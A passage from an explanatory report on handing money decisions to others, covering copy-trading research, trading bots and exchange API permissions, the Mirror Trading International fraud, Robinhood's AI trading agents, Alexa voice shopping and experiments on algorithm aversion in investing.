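The copiers were lucky that the top earner switched to asset B in the second round and did well. The group that could copy had the highest average earnings. Apesteguia and colleagues reasonably judge the choices by what students knew when they made them, and by that standard copying made the choices worse. The switch also shows that a leader's risk level can change from one round to the next.

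A ranking by return favours risk and luck even when no one has any skill. Suppose there are 10,000 traders, each with an expected yearly return of zero. Half trade cautiously, with 10% volatility, and half aggressively, with 40% volatility. If returns follow a bell curve, about 330 of the aggressive traders will gain more than 60% this year, and almost certainly none of the cautious ones will. The top of the ranking will therefore be aggressive traders who had a good year. Their expected return next year is still zero, and about one in 15 of them will lose more than 60%.

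Ranking traders by the Sharpe ratio, which adjusts returns for risk, would remove the aggressive traders' advantage, though the luckiest would still come first. *To follow or not to follow* (Dorfleitner, Fischer and colleagues, 2018) found a similar pattern on real platforms. Following the traders with the highest past returns led to large losses. Taking the Sharpe ratio into account improved the results, but only sophisticated strategies made money.

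### What followers have earned

Investors chase these rankings. In *What Drives Investment Flows into Social Trading Portfolios?*, Röder and Walter (2019) studied more than 5,300 portfolios and found that money followed raw rather than risk-adjusted returns. Past performance attracted money almost only to the very best performers.

*When Influence Misleads* (Joseph, Riedl and colleagues, 2025) analysed about six months of trades, mostly in currencies, by 164,634 eToro users in 2013. Nearly three-quarters of the users copied others. Their choice of whom to copy depended much more on how many followers a trader already had than on the trader's recent returns, and follower counts were barely related to those returns.

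Copied trades lost 0.61% on average, while the same people's own trades lost 0.07%. The gap isn't simply a result of worse traders choosing to copy, because the same people made both kinds of trades. People who changed leaders often did better than those who kept the same ones, though they may have been paying more attention in general.

Older data are more favourable to copying. *Prospect Theory for Online Financial Trading* (Liu, Nacher and colleagues, 2014) found that copying single trades did worse than trading alone, but that mirroring a trader did better than either. Whether copying beats trading alone therefore seems to depend on the period and on how people copy.

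For most savers, a cheap index fund is a better choice than copy trading or a trading bot. *Benefits from social trading?* (2016) covers certificates that let investors buy into portfolios run by users of the platform wikifolio. On average the certificates did not beat the market, although the best earned significant excess returns for a short time.

Followers also tend to get worse prices than the leader because they trade later. This is unavoidable with some meme coins, whose price rises by a formula with every purchase. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) calls the resulting gap in returns the "imitation penalty" and shows that it affects even followers who copy instantly.

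In ordinary markets, the gap is common but not inevitable. In *Beyond Profit Rankings*, Jia and Sun (2026) ran an automated copier with real money on Polymarket, a market for bets on future events. It paid more than the leader in 13 of 20 purchases and lost about $3 of the $20 it spent, but the test was far too small to show that copying loses money. A larger simulated test made $44 on 283 purchases, but would have lost money without one trade that made $56. Few people on Polymarket are worth copying. Of 1.5 million accounts in 2026, 69% had lost money, and the top 1% had made 89% of all gains.

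A follower might hope to leave when a leader starts trading recklessly. Peng (2026) tested whether this is feasible in *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups*, using data from Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange with public trading records. Of 10,395 accounts that had once held at least $25,000, a quarter blew up within 11 months. Peng counted an account as blown up if trading losses took it more than 70% below its peak without a prompt recovery, and excluded days when many accounts crashed together.

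In 69% of the blow-ups that Peng could analyse, there was no earlier change in behaviour, such as rising leverage or abandoned stop-losses. Only 9% of cases showed a change before the account had fallen by 10%. Peng concludes that followers are better off with a plain stop-loss, which reacts at least as early. This is probably right, but Peng does not report how often a stop-loss would also have removed followers from accounts that later recovered. Peng also selected accounts by size, so many of them may have had no followers.

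### Giving a bot access to an account

A trading bot follows a rule instead of a leader. A user might tell one to buy $100 of bitcoin after every 5% fall and sell $100 after every 5% rise. The bot will make small, steady gains while the price moves up and down, but it will keep buying if the price collapses. Many people buy or rent a ready-made bot instead, sometimes without seeing its rule, and then depend on the seller much as a follower depends on a leader.

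The bot also needs access to the user's account. Crypto exchanges usually provide it through an API key, a long code that lets another program send instructions. The user can typically choose whether the key allows the program to view the account, trade or withdraw money, and a trading bot doesn't need permission to withdraw.

Denying a bot permission to withdraw money is a good protection against theft, because neither the bot's seller nor a thief who steals the key can simply send the money elsewhere. Either can still lose it through bad trades, and a thief can make the account buy an obscure coin from them at an inflated price.

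Software can make larger mistakes when it can send money. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that an AI trading bot sent $250,000 instead of a small tip, and warns that users are responsible for such errors.

### A bot that made no trades

Customers of Mirror Trading International, a South African company, went further and handed over their bitcoin. Despite its name, the company offered a pooled fund rather than copy trading. It advertised a bot that would trade the pool's money, but according to CryptoSlate, any trading the pool did made no use of the bot. The CFTC's *AI Won’t Turn Trading Bots into Money Machines*, a warning from the US derivatives regulator, uses the case as its main example. Over about three years, the company's head, Cornelius Steynberg, stole more than $1.7 billion in bitcoin from at least 23,000 people. They could join with as little as $100 and no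 trading experience.

The regulator sued in June 2022. In April 2023 a federal court in Texas entered a default judgment, which courts can issue when a defendant does not contest a case. It ordered Steynberg to pay $1.73 billion to the victims and a penalty of the same amount, which the law firm Willkie described as the largest in the regulator's history. An order against the company followed in September. Victims may still recover only part of their money, since the company was already in liquidation.

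Keeping the bitcoin in their own exchange accounts, with a key that allowed trading but not withdrawals, would have protected these customers from this kind of theft. Studying the bot's strategy would not have helped, because the bot wasn't trading. The CFTC also tells people to distrust claims of perfect win rates and enormous returns, and points out that AI cannot predict sudden market changes.

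European regulators have paid more attention to legitimate copy-trading platforms. ESMA, the EU securities authority, issued guidance to national regulators in its *Supervisory Briefing on Copy Trading* (2023). According to Lambert's *ESMA Issues Copy Trading Supervisory Guidance* (2023), the briefing classes copy trading as either portfolio management or investment advice. Both are regulated services, so platforms must disclose costs and check whether the service suits the client.

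If platforms apply these rules well, a cautious client should not be able to follow a highly leveraged leader with one click. But the briefing is guidance, not a new law, so much depends on how national regulators enforce it. *Online Imitative Trading Practices* (2025), from IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, also sets out the benefits and risks of copy trading and the case for good practices.

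### AI agents that trade

An AI agent can now replace a fixed rule. In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood let technically skilled customers connect their own agents to its platform. In September it began offering ready-made agents, running on OpenAI and Anthropic models, to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Customers give instructions in plain English, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). They can ask for a single purchase, such as $200 of Ford stock, or for a strategy that looks for opportunities overnight.

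Each agent trades from a separate account. Customers can limit how much it trades at a time and can choose to approve each transaction first. If they don't require approval, the agent trades with full discretion. The separate account is probably the most useful safeguard, because it limits the total loss to the money the customer puts there, provided the agent cannot borrow.

Robinhood customers had opened more than 150,000 accounts for agents by late September, equal to about 0.5% of its customer base. Robinhood also says that agents transact nearly 30 million times a day. If all of those transactions came from these accounts, each account would average about 200 a day. Either a few accounts trade extremely often or the count includes more than completed trades.

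There is much less evidence on profits. Gaudeul and Giannetti have studied the adoption of trading algorithms in an experiment, but news coverage of agents that manage real money consists largely of individual stories. *People Are Using AI Agents to Manage Their Investments* (Small, 2026) describes agents with names like Alex, Sarah and Elena, and *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes Americans who build trading algorithms with AI. People with good results are probably more willing to talk to reporters.

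Bloomberg's *Robinhood’s AI Agents Won’t Help You Beat the Market* (2026) argues that most people who actively trade individual stocks lose money or underperform. Those who expect agents to change this should bear the burden of proof. Active traders as a group cannot beat the market, since one trader's gain relative to it is another's loss. Millions of customers are also getting access to the same few models, and some will pay for their agents' use of them, which raises the return they need.

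### Access, learning and discipline

Defenders say these services give ordinary people what only the rich used to have. Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, describes its agents as "tools once reserved for hedge funds, big banks, and quant firms". Paul (2015) argues more cautiously that copy-trading platforms offer a new kind of delegated portfolio management and can narrow the gap between what investors and their managers know. The same research also found a relatively high risk of extreme losses. Access to these services is valuable if the alternative is leaving money idle for decades, but a robo-advisor or index fund solves that problem with less risk.

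Followers may also learn by watching someone else trade, and bot users have to state their strategy clearly enough for a program to follow it. But Joseph and colleagues found that past returns on eToro did not predict later ones, so a few good months are little help in deciding whom to trust.

The discipline argument is more convincing for bots than for copy trading. Like a robo-advisor that rebalances on schedule, a bot follows its rule unless its owner switches it off. Someone who copies a trader also takes on that trader's habits, good or bad. Apesteguia and colleagues cite research by Pelster and Hoffmann in which eToro traders with followers were more prone to the disposition effect, perhaps because they did not want to admit a loss in public.

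Apesteguia and colleagues suggest advising followers to spread their money across several leaders with different investments. This would reduce the damage from any one leader's heavy losses, but in the 2013 eToro data, followers copied only about two leaders at a time.

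## Buying by voice assistant

People buy household goods far more often than they invest, so shopping seemed easy to hand over to software. In 2014 Amazon launched the Echo, a speaker with a voice assistant called Alexa. Owners can ask it to play music, set timers and order goods from Amazon.

### What Amazon and its rivals expected

Amazon sold Echos at or below cost and planned to make money from what owners bought later, according to Kanebridge News' *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*, a republished Wall Street Journal report from 2024. The plan failed, and Amazon's devices business, which also includes Kindles and video doorbells, lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. Former members of the Alexa shopping team said voice orders brought in no meaningful revenue.

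Other companies also invested in voice shopping. Google priced its own speakers very low, and in 2019 Walmart began taking orders through them. In China, the e-commerce company Alibaba launched a shopping speaker called Tmall Genie in 2017.

In the best-known forecast, OC&C Strategy Consultants expected American voice sales to rise from $1.8 billion in 2017 to $40 billion in 2022 (*Voice Shopping to Reach $40 Billion in U.S*, 2018). It estimated that each voice shopper spent $300 a year. At that rate, $40 billion would require about 133 million voice shoppers.

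The research firm eMarketer cut its forecast of how many Americans would buy through a smart speaker in 2020 from 23.6 million to 21.6 million (eMarketer's *Purchases Via Smart Speakers Are Not Taking Off*). If each spent $300, the total would have been about $6.5 billion, and sales would have had to grow sixfold in two years to reach OC&C's figure. Amazon has declined to say how much Echo owners buy, so the exact shortfall is unknown, but OC&C's forecast was probably several times too high.

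### How a voice order works

Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *Alexa, in you, I trust!*, used an Echo to send 1,000 shopping requests to Amazon's Indian store and collected the transcripts. Their request for a 12-pack of AAA batteries went like this:

1. Alexa chose one product, a pack of Duracell batteries, and described it as "a top result".
2. It gave the price, 550 rupees, and said where to find the delivery details.
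3. It added the pack to the customer's cart.
4. It told the customer to say "order it now" to buy the batteries.

The customer doesn't enter an address or card number, because Alexa uses the account's default settings for both (Amazon's *What Do I Need to Place Orders with Alexa?*). An owner can require a four-digit code by turning it on in the app's settings. Alexa then doesn't charge the card until someone says the code, according to Tom's Guide. The same settings let owners turn off voice purchasing or limit it to recognised family members (Amazon's *Turn Alexa Voice Purchasing On or Off*).

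Alibaba's speaker checks the buyer's voice instead of asking for a fixed code. It reads out a random number, and the customer repeats it. A child could learn a fixed code by listening to a parent, but overhearing the random number doesn't help anyone make a purchase.

### What the shopper gives up

A voice order is a form of action after approval, but the customer has only one product to approve. On a website, the shopper decides which products to compare and how much extra to pay for better quality, whereas a speaker's software makes both decisions before the shopper hears anything. In an example from Fortune (2017), someone who asks Alexa to add olive oil to the cart may prefer Californian oil, but has let Amazon choose.

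Dash and colleagues tested how good Alexa's choices were by running each search on Amazon's website at the same time. In about 68% of cases, the website ranked at least one other product above Alexa's choice. The researchers call these products more relevant, but Amazon's ranking is not a neutral measure of what customers want. So they also surveyed people about 30 requests where Alexa's choice differed from the website's top result. Respondents preferred the website's product about 73% of the time.

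The reasons Alexa gave were not much help either. It described 662 of its 1,000 choices as "Amazon's Choice" and 251 as "a top result". In 81% of cases, "a top result" did not match what survey participants took it to mean. Every "Amazon's Choice" product had an average rating of at least four out of five, but a customer could easily mistake a decent match for the best one.

Amazon also has a conflict of interest, because it sells its own brands. When the researchers asked for a hiking backpack, Alexa chose one from AmazonBasics. A single example does not show that Alexa favours these brands, but a customer who hears only one option cannot easily check whether it does.

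Shoppers give up much less when they reorder something. They have already chosen the product, and Alexa can find it in their order history.

### How many Alexa owners bought anything

In August 2018, the technology news site The Information reported that only about 2% of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice so far that year, and that about 90% of those buyers had not tried it again (Anand, 2018, *The Reality Behind Voice Shopping Hype*). Two people briefed on Amazon's internal numbers provided the first figure, and one of them provided the second.

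Amazon had sold about 50 million Alexa devices. If each had a different owner, about a million people had bought something by voice, and only about 100,000 of them had done it again. Retail Dive reported that Amazon disputed the numbers and that a spokesperson said "millions of customers use Alexa to shop". Amazon gave Quartz no alternative figures, according to *Almost no Alexa owners have bought anything with their voice*.

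Both statements could be true, depending on what counts as shopping. Anand's sources also said that 20% of owners had used voice commands for things like asking about deals or tracking a package. That would be roughly ten million people, most of whom had bought nothing by voice. Amazon's 2024 claim that more than half of Echo owners had used the device to shop is ambiguous in the same way.

Surveys from the time gave much higher figures. The research firm Voicebot.ai found that 26% of smart speaker owners had made a voice purchase, and that 16% shopped by voice every month. A survey by NPR and Edison Research found that more than 70% had bought something in the past three months, according to MarTech's *Amazon internal data suggest ‘voice-commerce’ virtually nonexistent*.

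Some of the gap comes from differences in the questions. Someone who bought batteries by voice in 2017 belongs in Voicebot.ai's 26% but not in The Information's 2%. But this can't explain how 16% could be shopping every month. Some respondents probably counted adding an item to a list, or remembered more purchases than they had made. The leaked figures are better evidence of completed orders because they reportedly come from Amazon's records, although their sources are anonymous.

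Amazon said voice shopping tripled in the 2018 holiday season (Reisinger, 2018, *Amazon Says Alexa Voice Shopping Tripled During 2018 Holiday Season*). If the leaked figures were roughly right, voice shopping would still have been rare after tripling.

### Purchase records from Alibaba

The best field evidence is more favourable to voice shopping. In *The Effect of Voice AI on Digital Commerce*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2021) used seven months of purchase records from Tmall, Alibaba's main retail site, to study 693 customers who started using a Tmall Genie in the first week of July 2019. These customers already spent more than others, so the researchers matched them with people of similar age, sex, buying history and interest in smart devices, then compared how the two groups' spending changed.

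Over the next four months, the speaker raised weekly spending by 16.6%, which was only 5.7 yuan, or about 80 US cents. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 5% to 28%.

The records contain about 5,000 voice orders out of 5.59 million purchases. The share is small partly because fewer than 2% of the customers in the data had the speaker. Speaker owners placed about seven voice orders each in four months, far more than the leaked figures suggest for Alexa owners, though new owners are probably the keenest users.

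At first they spent about 8.7 yuan a week on repeat purchases by voice, but from the eighth week only 1.5 yuan. By then the effect on their total spending was no longer statistically significant.

The increase may also have come from customers moving purchases from other shops to Alibaba, rather than consuming more. Sun and colleagues raise this possibility but could not check it. Most of what people bought through the speaker was things they needed anyway, such as mobile phone credit.

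Alibaba's own figures need more caution. *Millions in China Tapped ‘Voice Shopping’ During 11.11*, published on the company's news site, Alizila, reports more than a million voice orders during Alibaba's 2019 shopping festival. It also says these orders included 1.4 million tons of rice, which can't be right because that would be about a ton per order.

### Accidental orders and the Dash button

A smart speaker can pick up the voices of people who have no authority to spend the owner's money. In January 2017, news outlets reported that a six-year-old in Dallas had ordered a dollhouse and cookies through her family's Echo. When a television presenter in San Diego repeated the story on air, some viewers complained that their own devices had tried to order dollhouses. These stories show that a spoken confirmation is weak evidence of consent unless the device also checks who is speaking, though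 they don't show how common accidental orders are. Amazon offers a voice code partly to "prevent accidental orders" (Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa*).

Amazon's Dash button was a small wireless button that customers could stick to a washing machine or cupboard. They chose a product when they set it up, and each press ordered more of it. According to Shah, by mid-2017 more than 600 brands had buttons, and customers pressed them a total of four times a minute. That is about 5,800 presses a day, or fewer than ten per brand.

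Amazon's button showed a brand logo but no price. A consumer protection group in North Rhine-Westphalia sued, and on January 10, 2019 the Higher Regional Court in Munich ruled that the system was unlawful. German law requires an order button to carry the words "order with obligation to pay" or something equivalent (Osborne Clarke's *More haste, less speed*), and this one had no wording. The court also objected that Amazon reserved the right to change the price, delivery cost and brand (Associated Press' *Court orders Amazon to end Wi-Fi button purchases in Germany* (2019)).

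Amazon called the ruling "hostile to innovation" and said it stopped customers from deciding for themselves whether the service was convenient. The head of the consumer group replied that he had nothing against innovation unless it put consumers at a disadvantage and made prices hard to compare (Competition Policy International).

The consumer group had the better argument. Customers can sensibly agree in advance to buy more detergent, but that agreement means little if the seller can change both the price and the detergent. A maximum price would have solved much of the problem and kept the convenience. Voice orders have nearly the opposite weakness, because the customer hears the price but often hasn't chosen the product.

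### Why voice shopping stayed small

Voice assistants seem badly suited to browsing, judging by what people bought through them. Anand reported that Alexa shoppers tended to buy paper towels, detergent and other staples. eMarketer found that most purchases were reorders or things buyers did not need to inspect. OC&C's survey found a wider mix, with groceries at 20% of voice purchases, entertainment at 19% and electronics at 17% (Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Voice shopping through AI assistants will hit $40bn by 2022*).

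The Alibaba records support the same explanation. Owning the speaker raised spending on the kinds of goods people had bought before but had no clear effect on spending on new kinds. It also increased purchases of unfamiliar items on computers, perhaps because people asked the speaker about a product and then wanted to see it.

Distrust probably mattered too, especially distrust of the assistant's product choices. OC&C found that only 39% of consumers trusted the products that smart speakers selected for them. This is partly the browsing problem again, since people have good reason to doubt a recommendation when they can't see the alternatives. eMarketer blamed worries about privacy and payment security, but these seem less plausible because Echo owners had already put a microphone in their home, and those who could order by voice already had a card on file with Amazon.

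Errors may also explain why so many people stopped after one order, though indifference could explain it too. When a smart speaker misinterprets a request, the shopper often has to start again, which wastes the time that voice ordering was supposed to save.

Total voice sales probably stayed low mainly because few people needed the service. The difficulty of browsing by voice explains which goods people did buy, but ordering an Uber requires no browsing, and Alexa users have been able to do it since 2016. More than three years later, Uber was getting only a few hundred rides a day this way, less than 0.002% of its total, according to The Information. Most of these customers already had a phone that could order the ride and also show them a map. Amazon offered discounts on voice orders, but they didn't create a lasting habit.

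### Since Amazon rebuilt Alexa

Amazon has since rebuilt Alexa on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The new version, Alexa+, is now free for members of Amazon's Prime subscription service (Wassel, 2026, in *Amazon Prime members now get free Alexa+ access*). In May 2026, Amazon also changed the name of Rufus, the shopping assistant in its app and on its website, to Alexa for Shopping.

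*Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 400 million customers used Alexa for Shopping in the year to October 2026, and that interactions grew by 570%. Amazon also says that US users of the assistant spend 50% more per order than other customers. The assistant may have caused only part of this difference, as with Amazon's claim that users are more likely to buy.

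None of these figures counts voice orders, so they don't show whether language models have made people more willing to buy through a speaker.

Many of the assistant's new functions help customers manage purchases rather than choose them. Customers can ask it to edit shopping lists, explain a charge, or pause a recurring delivery. These tasks are sensible to delegate because the customer knows what the result should be and can easily check it.

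Recommendations from Amazon's assistant still differ from Amazon's search results. Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's AI Doesn't Read the Rankings* found that a high search rank does not get a product into the assistant's answers. The difference matters less on a screen, where shoppers can look at other products. But Amazon now sells advertising inside the assistant, which gives the company another reason to steer customers.

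In November 2026 Amazon began testing orders by text message with invited US customers. They send a written request or a photo, and Alexa finds products and builds a cart (EconoTimes' *Amazon Adds Text Ordering to Alexa for Shopping in U.S. Rollout* (2026)). Amazon plans to offer this to millions more people, although it requires a phone, which the Echo was meant to let people shop without.

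## Experiments on choosing a human or an algorithm to invest

Low demand for voice shopping may have causes other than an objection to software handling money. Paid experiments can test for that objection more directly by giving every participant the same investment task and a choice between a person and an algorithm.

### A fund manager or an algorithm

Germann and Merkle (2023) ran such an experiment with 114 students at the University of Mannheim. In each of 12 sessions, the student who did best on a test of financial knowledge and numeracy anonymously became the fund manager. The other students chose to tie their pay to either the manager or an algorithm.

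In each round, the manager and the algorithm faced the same choice between a bond that always paid €3 and a stock that paid €5 or €1. The stock had a 70% chance of paying €5 in a good state and a 30% chance in a bad one. Nobody knew the state, but it stayed the same for six rounds, so the payoffs gradually revealed it. The computer then drew a new state, and participants could switch between the manager and the algorithm. They made this choice ten times, and one randomly picked block of six rounds determined their pay.

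The algorithm followed Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability from new evidence. At the start, the stock is worth €3 on average, the same as the bond. After three straight payoffs of €5, the chance that the stock is in the good state is 0.7³ ÷ (0.7³ + 0.3³), or about 93%. The stock's expected payoff is then €3.68, so the algorithm buys it, although it will pay only €1 about a third of the time. As in real markets, even the best possible investor makes many choices that look like mistakes afterwards.

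When the human and the algorithm charged the same fee, 56% of participants began with the algorithm. That share fell to 44% by the fourth and fifth blocks, then rose to 63% in the last two. The average was 52%, which is no sign of algorithm aversion, though an experiment half as long might have given a different impression.

Participants cared much more about fees. When one option cost €1 more per block, only about one in seven people wanted it at the start, whether it was the human or the algorithm.

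Germann and Merkle also found no clear evidence that people lost confidence in the algorithm faster after errors, as Dietvorst and colleagues had reported for forecasts. Participants reacted 20% to 60% more strongly when the algorithm was behind than when it was ahead, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The algorithm's errors affected decisions to switch slightly less than the human's did. The experiment could detect a gap of about ten percentage points in overall choices, so it is stronger evidence against a strong aversion to algorithms among these students than against a mild one.

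Students may be unusually open to algorithms, so Germann and Merkle also used a 2019 survey of 2,061 German adults, 29% of whom had heard of investment algorithms. Of those, 48% said they would give a hypothetical €20,000 to an algorithm rather than a human fund manager, but only 7% reported using a robo-advisor. Stated willingness was again far higher than use, although the question did not let respondents choose neither.

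### Mistaking luck for skill

The algorithm earned 58 cents (about 3%) more per block than the human managers. Almost all of this difference came from skill, which Germann and Merkle define as choosing the option with the higher expected payoff, given the evidence so far. They count the difference between the actual and expected payoff as luck. For example, if a stock with an expected payoff of €3.68 pays €5, the extra €1.32 is luck.

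Participants mostly chose based on payoffs, even though they saw every decision and could have judged whether it was sensible. When the researchers split the previous block's results into skill and luck, luck strongly affected whom participants chose next, while skill had no clear effect. In 65% of the blocks that had a winner, luck was also the main reason that side won.

This may explain why the better investor gained so little ground over ten blocks. Real clients have a harder task, because they don't know the odds and rarely see what a rival would have done with their money. A robo-advisor's slightly better method could take many years to show in its returns, and a client who leaves after one bad year may be reacting to bad luck. Clients can recognise a lower fee much more easily than a better method.

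### Morally controversial stocks

Niszczota and Kaszás (2020), in *Robo-investment aversion*, concluded that people object to algorithms as investors. They ran five online experiments with 3,828 people and focused on "sin stocks", shares in companies that many people consider harmful, such as tobacco producers.

Three of the experiments involved hypothetical decisions. Participants rated how acceptable it would be for a fund manager or a computer algorithm to exclude certain companies from a fund or, in one case, to invest more in them. On a five-point scale, average ratings ranged from 2.95 to 3.48 for humans and from 2.58 to 2.83 for algorithms. Participants consistently preferred the human, but they weren't enthusiastic about giving a human this power either.

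In the fourth experiment, 705 participants chose between a neural network, a program that learns patterns from data, and a group of people who had predicted share prices well in a pilot study. Those who chose the more accurate one doubled their pay. Overall, 52% chose the algorithm, the same as the average in Mannheim. The share was 48% for controversial stocks and 57% for others.

In the fifth experiment, the researchers told participants that the humans and the algorithm were about equally accurate, and 57% chose the humans. Niszczota and Kaszás think many people in the fourth experiment had expected the algorithm to be more accurate, which hid their dislike of it. This is plausible, but the fifth experiment also dropped the bonus for choosing well, and that change could explain the result too.

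The evidence that moral questions make people more averse to algorithms is weak. Controversial stocks reduced use of the algorithm in the fourth experiment but made no difference in the fifth. In one of the hypothetical experiments, the preference for humans was stronger for ordinary stocks. The researchers suggest that a program can easily exclude all tobacco companies, while finding the worst carmaker takes judgement. This explanation may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

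### When the alternative is deciding alone

Experiments find more reluctance to use an algorithm when the alternative is people's own judgement, a choice many savers face. In *Algorithm Aversion as an Obstacle in the Establishment of Robo Advisors*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2022) gave 160 students at Ostfalia University in Germany four portfolio tasks. In each task, students could pick the shares themselves or use a robo-advisor that always chose the portfolio with the highest expected payment. They knew that the robo-advisor made optimal use of all the relevant data, but they chose it only about 40% of the time and earned less as a result.

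The students' pay was their portfolio's dividend divided by its variance, which rewarded them for reducing risk. In the easiest task, two shares each independently paid 8 units or nothing. Buying one of each gave an expected payment of €1.25, twice as much as buying two of the same share. In the hardest task, the shares did well or badly together, but one paid 4 or 0 units and the other 3 or 1. Splitting the money equally, a common rule of thumb, gave an expected payment of €1.13, while buying only the steadier share gave €2.50.

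A student who could see the answer to the easy task lost nothing by declining the robo-advisor. Others who declined it may have been overconfident, and no student saw any results until all four tasks were over. In one version, students chose portfolios for another student in the room, who could later ask them to justify their decisions. These students tried harder and did better, but used the robo-advisor no more often.

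An earlier Ostfalia experiment suggests that studies with small payments may understate people's reluctance to use algorithms. In *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) asked participants to imagine running a business that offered one of six services, from interpreting medical scans to choosing recipes. Participants could use human experts, who succeeded 60% of the time, or an algorithm that succeeded 70% of the time, and they earned €4 for a success. Choosing the humans therefore cost them 40 cents on average, whatever the service, but they did so more often when a mistake could endanger someone's life or freedom. None of the services involved investing, but people may well consider decisions about their retirement savings closer in seriousness to interpreting a medical scan than to choosing a recipe.

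In *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*, Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023) gave participants much more experience before they chose. Their 409 participants, mostly students at the University of Pisa, traded three fictitious stocks up to three times a day for three weeks. They spent one week trading alone and another with an algorithm that acted in every second round, then chose how to trade in the third week. Only 37% chose the algorithm.

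| Experiment | Alternative to the algorithm | Did pay depend on results? | Feedback before choosing | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germann and Merkle | Human manager | Yes | Results of both after every round | 52% on average |
| Niszczota and Kaszás, fourth experiment | Knowledgeable people | Yes | None | 52% |
| Niszczota and Kaszás, fifth experiment | Knowledgeable people | No | Told that both were about equally accurate | 43% |
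| Filiz and colleagues, portfolio tasks | Oneself | Yes | None | About 40% |
| Gaudeul and Giannetti | Oneself | Yes | A week of each | 37% |

When pay depended on results, people were about evenly split between choosing a human and choosing an algorithm, but most preferred their own decisions to an algorithm's. Feedback had no consistent effect, since the Pisa participants got plenty of it and were the least willing to delegate. In an experiment by Holzmeister and colleagues, people were more willing to delegate investments to an algorithm than to a person.

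The experiments can be compared only roughly, because their tasks and participants differed. None of those in the table let people choose among an algorithm, a human manager and investing for themselves, so they can't show how many people who refused the algorithm would also have refused a human manager. But wanting to make one's own decisions explains the pattern at least as well as disliking algorithms.

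### Which algorithms people adopt

Gaudeul and Giannetti tested four versions of their algorithm. The active version bought stocks that were likely to rise and sold those likely to fall. The passive version made no trades, which stopped people from making bad ones. Only some participants could override the algorithm's decisions.

They expected people to prefer the passive algorithm because it interferes less, but the active one was more popular. Among those who had used the algorithm in the second week, just before choosing, adoption was:

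| | No override | With override |
|---|---|---|
| Passive algorithm | 19% | 32% |
| Active algorithm | 41% | 50% |

Among people who had used the algorithm in the first week and then traded alone, all four versions had similar adoption rates, between 38% and 43%. These people seem to have forgotten the algorithm's details within a week. An override therefore helps persuade people who have just used the product, but there is much less evidence that it matters to those who remember the product only vaguely.

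Recent success had a stronger and more consistent effect. The quarter of participants with the worst results when trading alone adopted the algorithm 46% of the time, compared with 31% of those with the best results. People were also more likely to adopt an algorithm that had done well for them.

These results were again mostly due to luck. In this market the best possible strategy was right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for doing nothing. Someone who always sold after a rise and bought after a fall, as the disposition effect encourages, would have been right 45% of the time, so over one week a bad trader could easily do better than a good algorithm.

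People who showed less of the disposition effect were somewhat more likely to adopt the algorithm, so those who most needed help were less likely to choose it. This makes it harder for robo-advisors to attract bad traders, especially after a rising market has made those traders feel skilful.

When asked for their main reason, 40% of those who refused the algorithm said they liked to keep control, 25% thought the algorithm made their performance worse, and 18% said trading was fun. Among those who adopted it, 48% cited better performance, and another 31% said it freed their time or their mind.

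### Advice or action by default

*On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026) reports an experiment, run from the University of Essex, that tested how much it matters whether software carries out its own advice. The researchers recruited 1,000 people in the UK to manage an imaginary £50 over ten weeks in 2022, and later paid 100 of them the final value of their portfolios.

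One group invested alone. A second received weekly advice from an algorithm, based on a lottery choice that measured their attitude to risk. For the third, the algorithm carried out the same advice automatically unless they overrode it. About 80% of each group signed up, so offering an algorithm had little effect on the sign-up rate.

The groups then behaved very differently:

| | Alone | Advice only | Automatic, with override |
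|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks with a rebalancing trade that improved the portfolio | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| Risk spread correctly between two similar assets | 22% | 48% | 95% |
| Investors entirely in cash in week 10 | 39% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Average shortfall from the best portfolio | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |

The clearest test of skill was whether people spread their risk. Two of the assets each returned 280% of the investment in one of three equally likely situations and 10% in the other two, but their high returns came in different situations. Holding equal amounts of both returned 145% in two of the three situations, with the same average return as holding either one alone and much less risk. Most people investing alone missed this chance to reduce their risk.

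The last row compares certainty equivalents. A certainty equivalent is the guaranteed sum that a person would value as much as a risky investment, so it accounts for how much they dislike risk. By this measure, automatic investing was worth about £7.45 more than investing alone, on a starting sum of £50.

That figure is much too high to apply to real savings. The cash-like asset lost 10% a week, which would turn £50 into about £17 over ten weeks, so doing nothing cost far more than it does in real life. The first two groups also started with all their money in that asset, and it stayed there until they acted. Lambrecht and colleagues warn against using their results to predict gains in real markets.

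The benchmark is also accurate only if one lottery choice correctly measured each person's attitude to risk. Someone who overrode the algorithm because they wanted more risk would count as making a mistake. But mismeasured risk attitudes can't explain all the errors. One asset was worse than a mix of the others in every situation, and people investing alone still put 14% of their money in it. People with either form of robo-advice put in about 5%.

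The experiment shows convincingly that carrying out advice automatically helps more than giving advice alone. The two algorithm groups had the same recommendations and the same freedom to reject them. However, many people did nothing, and the recommendations were then carried out in only one of the groups.

### Trust and the fear of risk

Default execution keeps people invested even if risk still worries them. Trust in a manager might reduce the worry itself. The economists Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny proposed this idea in 2015 as the "money doctors" theory, comparing money managers to doctors who reassure their patients. In their theory, clients pay high fees for ordinary investments because a trusted manager makes risk easier to bear.

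Germann, Loos and Weber (2018), in *Trust and Delegated Investing*, set out the model and tested it. It uses the same trade-off between return and risk as the standard rule for choosing a share in stocks, with two changes. The manager's fee reduces the return, and the client's risk aversion, which the model calls anxiety, depends on who manages the money:

Share in the risky asset = (expected excess return − fee) ÷ (anxiety × variance)

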